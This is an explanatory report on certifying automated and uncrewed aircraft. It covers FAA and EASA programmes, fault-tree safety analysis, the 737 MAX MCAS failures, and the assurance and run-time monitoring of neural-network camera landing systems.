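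Wisk, which Boeing owns, is developing Gen 6, a four-passenger electric air taxi with no pilot's seat. Wisk aims to have it certified before the end of the decade. The company is a partner in the Texas part of the FAA's programme but has acknowledged that it may not carry passengers during the programme's three years, according to DroneXL (2026).

EHang's EH216-S already has the approvals that Wisk wants, though from a different regulator. It has two seats, 16 electric motors and no flight controls for the passengers. Staff at a command centre on the ground supervise it as it flies planned routes. If a motor fails, the others can keep it in the air, which is essential because it has no wings to glide on. The Civil Aviation Administration of China issued its type certificate in October 2023 and a production certificate in April 2024. In March 2025 it gave operator's certificates to two companies,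 one in Guangdong and one in Hefei, allowing them to fly paying passengers, initially on sightseeing trips. Short flights on fixed routes avoid many of the diversion and weather problems that a Caravan faces on a 500-mile journey.

| Company | What it has demonstrated or does | Approval for flight without a pilot aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Joby (Caravan) | Coast-to-coast flights with a safety pilot | Experimental certificate, with a safety pilot on the crossing; no type certificate for the automated version |
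| Reliable Robotics (Caravan) | Short uncrewed flight in 2023; Albuquerque flight in 2026 | Permission for test flights; FAA has accepted its certification plan |
| Elroy Air (Chaparral) | Uncrewed deliveries in Louisiana | Permission for demonstrations; no type certificate |
| Merlin | Test flights of a cockpit assistant | None for civil freighters |
| Pyka (Pelican Spray) | Commercial crop spraying | FAA exemption; no type certificate |
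| Wisk (Gen 6) | Test flights without passengers | Permission for test flights; no type certificate |
| EHang (EH216-S) | Passenger flights in China | Chinese type, production and operator's certificates |

### How the rules allow these flights

The FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP) covers conventional aeroplanes such as the Caravan as well as the electric vertical take-off aircraft it is named after. In March 2026 the government chose eight projects, spanning 26 states, from more than 30 proposals, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Future of Aviation Is Here* (2026). Many of the aircraft have pilots. The programme will run for three years from the first project's start, and the FAA will use data from it to write permanent rules.

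FAA's *eIPP Announcement Fact Sheet* says that the programme is not a way round certification and that it admits only aircraft already going through type certification. FLYING's *Elroy Air's Autonomous Chaparral Delivers Lunch on A-to-B Flight* describes it as easing restrictions on aircraft that the FAA has not certified. The two accounts are compatible because the programme is meant to allow some commercial flights while certification continues. An experimental certificate normally forbids carrying goods or people for payment. A participating company gets experience and perhaps revenue earlier, but it still needs the FAA to approve its design.

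Drones below 55 pounds come under different rules. They must normally stay within their operator's sight, and companies that want to fly them farther need case-by-case approval. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general framework, Part 108, for routine low-altitude flights beyond the operator's sight. It would cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds, which includes Pyka's sprayer but not a loaded Caravan, which weighs more than 8,000 pounds.

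More than half the comments on the FAA's proposed drone rule concerned who should give way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Drones would have priority over some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The exceptions include aircraft taking off or landing and those in the controlled airspace around larger airports, as Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains. Small drones would not have to carry radar to detect every aircraft that isn't broadcasting, but a pilot cannot give way to a drone too small to see. The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which went under government review on 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

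European rules depend on the risk of the flight. Low-risk flights need no prior approval. For riskier flights, which EASA puts in the "specific" category, the operator assesses the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and a national authority decides whether the precautions are sufficient. Passenger flights always fall into the "certified" category, which requires an approved aircraft, an approved operator and a licensed remote pilot. A demonstration flight in Europe therefore does not make EHang's Chinese certificate valid there.

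China also requires certification for its larger civil drones. Because no existing standard suited the EH216-S, the Chinese regulator wrote special conditions for it in 2022 and judged the design against them. Other regulators may ask for different evidence, so EHang's certificate shows only that the Chinese regulator found the aircraft safe enough for flights in China.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

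Joby's crossing used one remote pilot for one aircraft, plus a safety pilot, which is more people than an ordinary Caravan flight needs. The commercial case for remote supervision depends largely on using fewer people than an ordinary flight. The FAA has no general figure for how many large aircraft one person may supervise. Its rules for small drones limit a pilot to flying one at a time without a waiver, although it has let some delivery companies assign many drones to a single pilot. Wisk has proposed having each supervisor oversee up to three air taxis.

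Suppose each aircraft needs a supervisor's urgent attention 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A person supervising three aircraft would face two or more urgent problems at once for about 18 minutes in every 1,000 hours. With ten aircraft, that would rise to more than four hours. Having a spare supervisor ready to help would make supervising ten more workable.

But the problems will often share a cause. A line of thunderstorms can force every aircraft bound for the same airport to divert. A failed satellite network can cut off a whole fleet, leaving the supervisor unable to help any of the aircraft. Controllers would then have to clear a path for several aircraft at once, each following its own lost-link plan.

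## Getting a conventional flight-control system approved

The American companies flying automated Caravans still need a kind of approval that every airliner autopilot already has. Engineers write all the rules that a conventional system follows. To get one approved, the manufacturer works out how each function could fail and how bad the result would be, then shows that the worst results are rare enough. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the requirement is section 25.1309 of the aviation regulations. In its August 2024 guidance, AC 25.1309-1B, the FAA accepts two standards from the engineering society SAE International for this work, ARP4754B for developing aircraft and their systems and ARP4761A for safety analysis methods.

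### From a function to a permitted failure rate

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, often before they have chosen any parts. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped, operated when it shouldn't, or went wrong without warning.

Trim is one such function. A motor tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the pilots do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. Part of an assessment might look like this, although the ratings depend on the aircraft:

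| Failure | Effect | Class | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motor stops | Pilots hold the nose steady by hand | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| The motor runs by itself and the pilots stop it late | Heavy control forces and an overloaded crew | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| The motor runs by itself and the pilots cannot recover | Loss of the aircraft | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

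The last two rows start with the same fault and differ only in how the pilots cope. The permitted rate can therefore change a hundredfold depending on how pilots are expected to respond.

British regulators worked out these rates for Concorde in the 1960s, and the FAA has kept them because aircraft designed to them have proved acceptably safe. Manufacturers may not make a risk look smaller by averaging it over parts of the flight where the failure doesn't matter. If a failure matters only during landing, its rate has to be low enough for the landing itself, regardless of how long the cruise lasted.

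Designers then choose an arrangement of parts that should meet the limits. They analyse it on paper and again when the design is final. They work from the bottom up by asking what would happen if each component failed. This tends to catch only the common failures, such as a lost signal. It might miss, in the FAA's example, an intermittent short circuit that also defeats the monitor meant to detect it. Designers also work from the top down, starting with the disaster and mapping its possible causes in a fault tree.

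### A fault tree with two channels and one power supply

Suppose that two electronic channels move an aircraft's elevators and that either can do the job alone. Losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and both draw their electricity from a supply that fails once in 10 million. For a one-hour flight, the tree is:

- Loss of both channels, caused by either of these:
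  - Failure of the shared power supply: 1 in 10 million
  - Separate failures of both channels: 1 in 10 billion
    - Channel A: 1 in 100,000
    - Channel B: 1 in 100,000

Where both events must happen, engineers multiply the probabilities. Where either is enough, they add them, which is accurate when the numbers are this small:

*10⁻⁷ + (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵) = 1.001 × 10⁻⁷*

The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the limit, and the shared power supply accounts for 99.9 per cent of it. Making both channels ten times more reliable would reduce the total by only 0.1 per cent. Giving each channel its own supply would cut the total to about 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. The rule against single failures would forbid the shared supply whatever the total.

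Engineers also look for other ways both channels could fail together. The wiring for both may run through one compartment. A burst tyre or a lightning strike could damage both, and a mechanic could make the same mistake on both.

Hidden failures can also invalidate the calculation. Suppose channel B now has its own supply but is an unmonitored standby that mechanics check every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, the chance that it has failed is about 1 in 100. Multiplying that by channel A's 1 in 100,000 gives 1 in 10 million, the same as with the shared supply.

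Until 2024, American regulations did not prevent the certification of an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Under the new rule, a manufacturer must eliminate such combinations where practical and limit the chance of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000. Checking channel B every 100 hours would satisfy that limit, but the combined risk would still be ten times too high, so mechanics would have to check it every ten hours. A monitor that reports the failure immediately would be much better. EASA adopted similar criteria in January 2020.

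### Why flying cannot prove one in a billion

If a system fails at a rate of *r* per hour, its chance of getting through *T* hours without a failure is *e⁻ʳᵀ*. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* × *T* is about 3. After *T* hours with no failures, an engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below

*3 ÷ T*

Showing a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour takes three billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to log that many hours, and a significant design change would weaken the evidence already collected.

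Correcting faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued to the reliability that flight control needs, programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Speeding up the tests helps little, because a flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second and testers must also establish the right answer to each.

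Engineers therefore have to calculate the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours fails often enough to measure, since the same thousand aircraft would have about three such failures in a month. Service records can supply these rates, which go at the bottom of the fault tree. The system's layout and evidence that the parts fail independently justify combining them into the much smaller rate at the top. Flight and simulator tests then check that a failure has the effect the engineers predicted.

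### Why software has a level of rigour and no failure rate

Unlike wear in a pump, a software mistake is present in every copy from the first day, and it causes a failure only when certain inputs expose it. Separately written programs, like those on the Space Shuttle, may protect against a shared mistake, but Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment could show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

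Engineers therefore don't put a number for programming mistakes in the fault tree. The FAA instead asks for planned work to find and correct mistakes, with more of it where a failure would do more harm. For software, the accepted standard is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count its objectives at each level:

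| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |

Software whose failure cannot affect safety is Level E and has no objectives to meet.

At the higher levels, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. Testing also becomes more thorough. Suppose a program should move the stabiliser only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the wing's angle of attack is high. At Level C, the tests must run that instruction at least once. At Level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false.

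All these tests check the program against its requirements, so if a requirement is dangerous, the program can pass every test and still crash the aircraft.

It is not obvious how meeting 71 objectives makes a catastrophe sufficiently unlikely. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the work increases confidence that the software contains no serious fault at all. If *p* is the probability that it is free of faults, and faulty software has a chance *q* of failing on any one flight, the chance of completing *n* flights without a failure is

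*p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ*

The first term stays the same however many flights the fleet makes. If *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failure is 99.6 per cent over the first 5,000 flights and still 99 per cent over 100 million. Before approval, a manufacturer may have made only about 1,000 test flights. On this theory, approval rests on confidence in the first few months of a small fleet. If there is no failure in those months, that record supports confidence in the next few months, when the fleet is larger.

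This explains why certification can work without a measured failure rate, but nobody has established what *p* is. The three researchers proposed asking certifiers for estimates. Even a *p* of 0.99 would be worrying, because one approved program in a hundred would have a serious fault, and an airliner carries many programs.

Engineers can sometimes work out how likely a known software fault is to occur in flight. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a terrain warning system. Correcting a supplier's software may mean reopening its certification, so the regulator needs to know how often real flights would trigger the fault. Engineers can calculate this exactly if the program's logic is simple enough, or estimate it by running the program on random inputs. Both methods require knowing what inputs the program will receive in flight.

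### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that MCAS operated only with the autopilot off, the flaps up and a high angle of attack. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

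On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the final few. All 189 people aboard died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault, switched off the trim motor and landed safely.

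Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right. The crew apparently switched off the trim motor, but MCAS had already left the aircraft so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling back hard on the controls. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

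Boeing had considered that MCAS might operate when it should not, and had rated this hazard "major" in normal flight. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not reproduce the false sensor reading that might cause this, so the test pilots faced a trim problem without the shaking column or the conflicting displays. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and react immediately. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as assumed.

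A single sensor was acceptable because Boeing had rated the failure "major." If a sensor gave a badly false reading once in 200,000 flight hours, which is within the limit for a major failure, a fleet of 350 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have about five such readings a year. To keep the resulting crashes to one in a billion flight hours, crews could mishandle no more than one in 5,000 false readings. Boeing had no evidence that pilots were that reliable. If it had rated the failure catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have required it to use both sensors.

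Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed turns, then revised it in March 2016 for low-speed flight as well. After this major design change, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator but did not change its rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, later examined the approval. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS changed from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". Reuters quotes the panel's finding that Boeing never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in its certification documents.

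The approval rules encouraged this piecemeal approach. The MAX was legally a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so under the Changed Product Rule Boeing had to reassess only the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected. The JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that the process did not adequately address the combined effect of many small changes or how the crew would cope with them.

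The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who could approve parts of the design on its behalf. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says the panel found "undue pressures" on these employees and "inadequate awareness" of MCAS at the FAA. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had assigned too few specialists. Some delegation is hard to avoid, because the manufacturer employs the people who know the design best. But the regulator must know enough to decide which parts to examine itself, and the FAA understood too little about MCAS to choose it for its own review.

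### What changed, and how far the changes have gone

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each high reading, and never push the nose down harder than the pilots could counter with the control column. The first safety issues listed in the FAA's review (2021) are the original system's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands.

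A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses for work the FAA delegates, and supervisors may not interfere with those employees. The act also called for clearer documentation of how systems fail and how quickly pilots respond, and the FAA included this in its 2024 guidance. Manufacturers should not substitute crew action for sound design. In 2019, the NTSB had pressed for stricter checks on assumptions about pilots. Aerospace America reported that the NTSB recommended tests covering all the alerts pilots might face at once.

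The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (April 2024) extended another requirement to aircraft manufacturers, who must run a formal system for finding hazards in their own work and checking that their fixes are effective.

The new section 25.1309 took effect in September 2024 and applies mainly to new applications, so by the end of 2026 it had had little time to affect aircraft in service. Boeing applied for the MAX's approval in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. At that pace, an airliner whose maker applied on the day the new rule took effect would receive approval in about May 2029.

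Changes to existing aircraft types remain a weak point. The JATR wanted regulators to judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew. The FAA's 2024 guidance still leaves such changes to case-by-case decisions under the Changed Product Rule, although the manufacturer must at least assess how each change affects the existing safety analysis.

The 2020 act barred the FAA from approving airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, but Congress later exempted the MAX versions still awaiting approval. In return, Boeing must give the fleet an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

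In 2019 the FAA withdrew Boeing's delegated authority to issue the certificates that declare each newly built MAX fit to fly. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks.

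## Getting a landing system approved when it learned from data

Every command from a conventional autopilot follows from a rule that an engineer wrote. A system that lands an aircraft by camera usually contains a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers called weights. A computer, rather than an engineer, adjusts them until the network gives the right answers on a large collection of examples, a process called machine learning. The manufacturer must still show that dangerous failures are rare enough, but much of the usual evidence is uninformative for a neural network.

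Manufacturers accept the difficulty of getting a learned system approved because hand-written rules for finding a runway in an image tend to fail when the light, the weather or the paint changes. A camera also needs no transmitters at the airport and no satellite signal, so it could bring automatic landing to small airports and keep it working when someone jams satellite navigation.

### From a picture to a position

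A camera in the nose produces a grid of brightness values. The network's first layer multiplies the values in each small patch by its weights and adds them up, giving a large result where the patch contains a feature such as a sharp edge. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, so it can respond to combinations such as two long converging lines. The last of many layers gives the positions of the runway's four corners in the picture.

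To train the network, developers mark the corners in thousands of pictures. The computer compares the network's answer with the marked corners, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops shrinking. The developers then freeze the weights.

The rest is ordinary geometry, which conventional software can do. A runway of known width looks narrower from further away:

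*distance = focal length × runway width ÷ width in the picture*

The focal length here is in pixels. With a focal length of 3,500 pixels, the near end of a runway 45 metres wide spans 52.5 pixels when it is 3,000 metres away. The sideways position comes from comparing the two ends. If the aircraft is to the right of the centreline, the near end appears further left than the far end, by

*focal length × sideways offset × (1 ÷ distance to near end − 1 ÷ distance to far end)*

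The vertical gap between the two ends gives the height in the same way. For a runway 3,000 metres long, an error of a single pixel has these effects:

| Distance to the runway | Error in the calculated distance | Error in the sideways position |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 metres | 58 metres | 1.7 metres |
| 1,000 metres | 6 metres | 0.4 metres |
| 300 metres | 0.6 metres | 0.1 metres |

The method therefore becomes more accurate just as the aircraft needs it. But as the aircraft crosses the start of the runway, the near corners leave the bottom of the picture. The system then needs the runway's edges or markings to stay on the centreline, and probably a radio altimeter to time the flare. It also needs an accurate database. If the database lists a 60-metre-wide runway as 45 metres wide, every calculated distance will be a quarter too short, however precisely the network finds the corners.

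### Camera-guided landings so far

Airbus began its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project, ATTOL, in June 2018. By the time it ended in mid-2020, an A350-1000 had taxied, taken off and landed using image recognition in place of an instrument landing system. About 450 of the project's more than 500 flights only collected video. Six flights, with five take-offs and landings each, tested the automatic system. Even if all 30 landings were flawless, they would show only that fewer than one landing in ten would go wrong, with 95 per cent confidence. Airbus did not announce how far from the intended spot the aircraft touched down.

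DragonFly followed in November 2020 and addressed bad weather, late line-ups with the runway and airfields without landing equipment. By early 2023 Airbus was testing it on an A350-1000, including automatic diversion and landing if the crew could no longer fly. Its successor, Optimate, began in 2023 with an A350 cockpit mounted on a road vehicle and is due to end with an automatic flight from gate to gate. In June 2026 Airbus took a camera-landing demonstrator to a technology fair in Paris. The company wants to use the camera as an additional, independent source of position, and describes the technology as "far from commercial certification".

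Daedalean, a Swiss company founded in 2016, has concentrated on smaller aircraft. Its first joint research project with EASA used visual landing guidance as the example, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*. Daedalean says it also worked with the FAA on a 140-page report about neural-network landing guidance for light aircraft, which the FAA published in 2022.

In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, Scerri (2025) interviewed Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur. Gouverneur described a 70-nautical-mile circuit in which a Bell OH-58 helicopter found its position using only the terrain below, with no satellite signal, and then made a camera-guided landing. At a helipad, the system can use a printed pattern like a QR code, which is a much easier target than a worn runway in the rain. He gave no figures for landing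 accuracy.

### Why the usual evidence says little

Engineers can divide a conventional requirement into pieces until each one matches a few lines of code. They cannot do this with "find the runway". They can specify how accurately the network must locate the runway's corners, but the training images determine what it treats as a runway. If every runway in those images is dark asphalt, a reviewer cannot tell from the code that pale concrete might cause trouble.

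Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why code tests also lose their value. Running every instruction in ordinary software takes many tests, but a single picture exercises every part of a network to some degree, so one test can reach 100 per cent coverage while showing almost nothing. The engineers, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also warn that a network trained on powerful computers may give different answers on the much smaller one aboard the aircraft, because of differences between the two.

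A landing network can be tested on pictures that were not used to train it. Suppose it finds the runway in all 10,000 of them. If the pictures are independent, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 3,300. But 10,000 frames of video may come from only 20 approaches, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent. Success on all 20 approaches shows, with the same confidence, only that the network would fail on fewer than about one approach in seven.

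A test can also omit conditions that matter. Suppose one landing in 200 is on a snowy runway, the network fails on half of those, and the test pictures contain no snow. The network would fail on one landing in 400 and could still get a perfect test score. Certification therefore requires developers to find the model's limits and show that those limits are acceptable, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

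### EASA's method, step by step

EASA's replacement for the missing evidence is learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the finished model performs well enough on new inputs. EASA and Daedalean developed the idea in their first joint report. The current version is in a 283-page concept paper from March 2024.

A manufacturer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, called the operational design domain. For a landing camera, this might mean daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, paved runways between 30 and 60 metres wide, and the last 3 kilometres of the approach. Someone then has to make sure the system is used only in those conditions. A pilot can easily tell day from night but may find it harder to judge whether visibility is 5 kilometres or 4.

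The operating conditions determine what data the developers need. If they distinguish five kinds of light, four kinds of weather, four runway surfaces, three approach slopes and five ranges of distance, there are 1,200 combinations, and 100 pictures of each makes 120,000. Some combinations, such as low sun on wet concrete, are rare, so developers may fill the gaps with computer-generated pictures. They then have to show that the network responds to these as it does to real ones. They must also check the marked corners, since a badly marked picture trains the network to make the same mistake. The final test pictures must be kept apart from those used for training. Counting combinations cannot reveal a factor that nobody listed, such as fresh tyre marks or a row of construction lights.

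Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for the machine learning, which turns the drawing into a W. There, developers specify the data, train the model and test it. They then convert the model for the aircraft's computer, show that the conversion has not made it worse, and test it as part of the complete landing system. If they later change the computer, they have to work out which tests to repeat.

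The hardest evidence to get is about generalisation, which is how well the model performs on new inputs. EASA wants a measurable limit on this. Showing that a landing camera fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches would take about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. Three hundred aircraft carrying the camera, each landing three times a day, would record that many in about a year, but developers would also need an accurate record of each aircraft's actual position.

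EASA also asks whether small changes, such as noise in the picture or dirt on the lens, can greatly alter the system's output. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will move the system's estimate of a corner's position by more than a given distance. Such a proof covers only slight variations on known pictures, so it does not cover snow on a runway. MLEAP, a research project run for EASA, spent two years looking for practical ways to show that a system generalises, has enough data and is robust. It tried them on air traffic speech recognition, drone collision avoidance and maintenance inspection, but not on landing.

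Explainability serves different purposes for developers and pilots. Developers might use a heat map, which marks the parts of the camera picture that most affected the network's output. If the brightest part is a hangar beside the runway, the network may have learned to recognise one airport rather than runways in general. A pilot on final approach has no time to study a heat map, but could see at a glance whether an outline drawn over the camera picture fits the real runway. EASA also requires the system to record data so that the manufacturer can monitor it in service and investigators can examine it after an accident.

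How much of this applies depends partly on which of EASA's AI levels the system falls under. A camera-based landing system that only showed a pilot how far the aircraft was from the correct path would be at Level 1, one that steered under a pilot's supervision would be at Level 2, and one that landed with little or no supervision would be at Level 3. EASA divides each level into A and B.

The AI levels are separate from the software levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for now, EASA will accept learned components only at software level C or below, and only if they learned from labelled examples before installation. A manufacturer cannot avoid this restriction by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system. This rules out the use airlines would probably value most, guiding an airliner to touchdown in fog, because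 a failure there could be catastrophic and the software would therefore have to meet level A.

### The FAA's approach and the joint standard

The FAA began later and chose to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. A manufacturer proposes the evidence for its own product, and the FAA records what they agree in an issue paper. The agency's 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned systems, whose weights stay fixed after approval, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. The FAA will start with learned systems in uses where a failure would do little harm. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design the system.

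Airlines fly the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic, so manufacturers want one set of requirements. Since 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only models with fixed weights that were trained on labelled examples, and only up to software level C. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments.

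| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | AI Levels 1 and 2 | In use as guidance since March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, issue 3 | Adds Level 3 and learning by trial and error | Draft; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications under the EU's AI Act | Proposed in November 2025, not adopted |
| FAA roadmap | Principles for assuring the safety of AI | Published in 2024; contains no detailed rules |
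| ARP6983 / ED-324 | How to develop a learned component | Draft |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September EASA still had to respond to comments on its proposed specifications and publish a second proposal with requirements for particular areas of aviation. Until EASA adopts these rules, it writes special conditions for each project. The joint standard was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December. The delay matters because EASA wanted to draw on the standard in its own rules.

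The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft standard pays too much attention to how developers built a model and too little to the model itself. For a landing camera, the FAA would want measurements such as the expected error in the estimated corner positions, how far those estimates move when the picture changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. This is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But like any test, these measurements apply only to conditions that somebody thought to include.

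### A monitor and a simpler system

A manufacturer can also limit the harm from a wrong answer. A run-time monitor, which can be conventional software, checks the network's output during flight. If a check fails, the monitor disconnects the network and a simpler, proven system takes over. In a camera-guided landing, the ordinary autopilot might abandon the approach and climb away. At a panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby argued that learned components need such "guardrails" to detect the fault, alert the pilot and return the aircraft to a safe mode.

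The monitor can compare the position calculated from the camera image with the satellite position and the radio altimeter reading. It can reject an answer that puts the aircraft 50 metres to one side of where it was a fraction of a second earlier. It can also check the runway corners against each other. Four corners give eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns. If the network misplaces one corner by 20 pixels, no position and attitude will fit all four well.

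Suppose the network produces a dangerous output on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those. Dangerous outputs then get through on one approach in a million, which is the FAA's limit for landing too short, too long or too far to one side. This calculation holds only if the network and the monitor fail for unrelated reasons. If the monitor misses one dangerous output in 20 because the same conditions cause both to fail, the rate is 50 times the limit.

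The corner check, for example, does little to catch an error that moves two corners together. Suppose the network mistakes the edge of a paved area, 100 metres before the runway, for the start of the runway. At 3,000 metres, the calculated and actual widths of the far end differ by less than half a pixel, which no monitor could distinguish from noise. The aircraft would aim about 100 metres short. A satellite position would reveal the error unless someone were jamming the signal.

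This is a problem for camera landing in general, because the monitor works best where the aircraft already has another accurate source of position and so needs the camera least. At a small airport with no radio beams and no usable satellite signal, the monitor can make only rough comparisons.

The fallback also needs time and height. At 50 feet, an aircraft on a normal approach is about four seconds from the ground if it does not flare, and if it goes around, it will sink further before it climbs. A more sensitive monitor catches more errors but causes more needless go-arounds. A monitor that rejected one good approach in 100 from below 100 feet would cause ten times as many of these late go-arounds as the FAA allows for fail-passive landings in fog.

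### What regulators have approved

No regulator is known to have approved a learned landing system for civil aircraft, or any other learned component in a cockpit. Two much more modest products have come closest to approval.

Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a slower calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the software is classed as level D. Collins chose this function mainly to test the approval process. After more than a year of work, the FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The agreement is an important precedent, but it does not approve a product, and no approval has been made public.

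Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to spot other aircraft and alert the pilot. It was to be certified at software level C, and by June 2025 FAA and EASA officials had completed two of four audits, according to AIN (2025). Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected approval date, but by the middle of that year the company was aiming for December. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later said that an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

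In January 2026 the defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus says civil work will continue, but most of the uses it lists are military, including missiles and interceptors. In its announcement, Destinus calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but does not name a certificate.

A third product, which EASA approved in July 2026, warns pilots of Embraer's E2 jets when the aircraft is likely to run off the end of the runway. Nothing published shows that this system learned from data. It could easily be mistaken for the first approved AI system, because Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that the first approvals might be for systems of this kind. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions "predictive algorithms", but conventional software can also predict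 a stopping distance.

EASA is therefore behind its own expectations. In October 2024, Soudain said that its framework would allow a first Level 1 system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Almost a year after the end of 2025, there is still no public sign of such a certification. EASA's first timetable ran to 2035 and began with assistance for pilots, so a delay at this stage also makes the later steps less certain.

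### Whether the new methods are enough

Most people who build these systems think aviation needs no new theory of safety. On the panel that Evans reports, Kyle Ford of Collins argued that engineers should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on the aircraft, whether or not it uses a neural network. Once a network's weights are frozen, the same input always gives the same output. Developers can also keep the learned part small. Durand said only three functions in Joby's automation use machine learning: navigation without satellites, obstacle detection and terrain awareness.

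A network whose weights are frozen after training gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. This helps engineers investigate a fault, but they still cannot predict the output for a new image, and a landing camera never receives the same image twice. Even frames taken a second apart differ in almost every pixel, and engineers have no rule for telling which differences will change the network's output.

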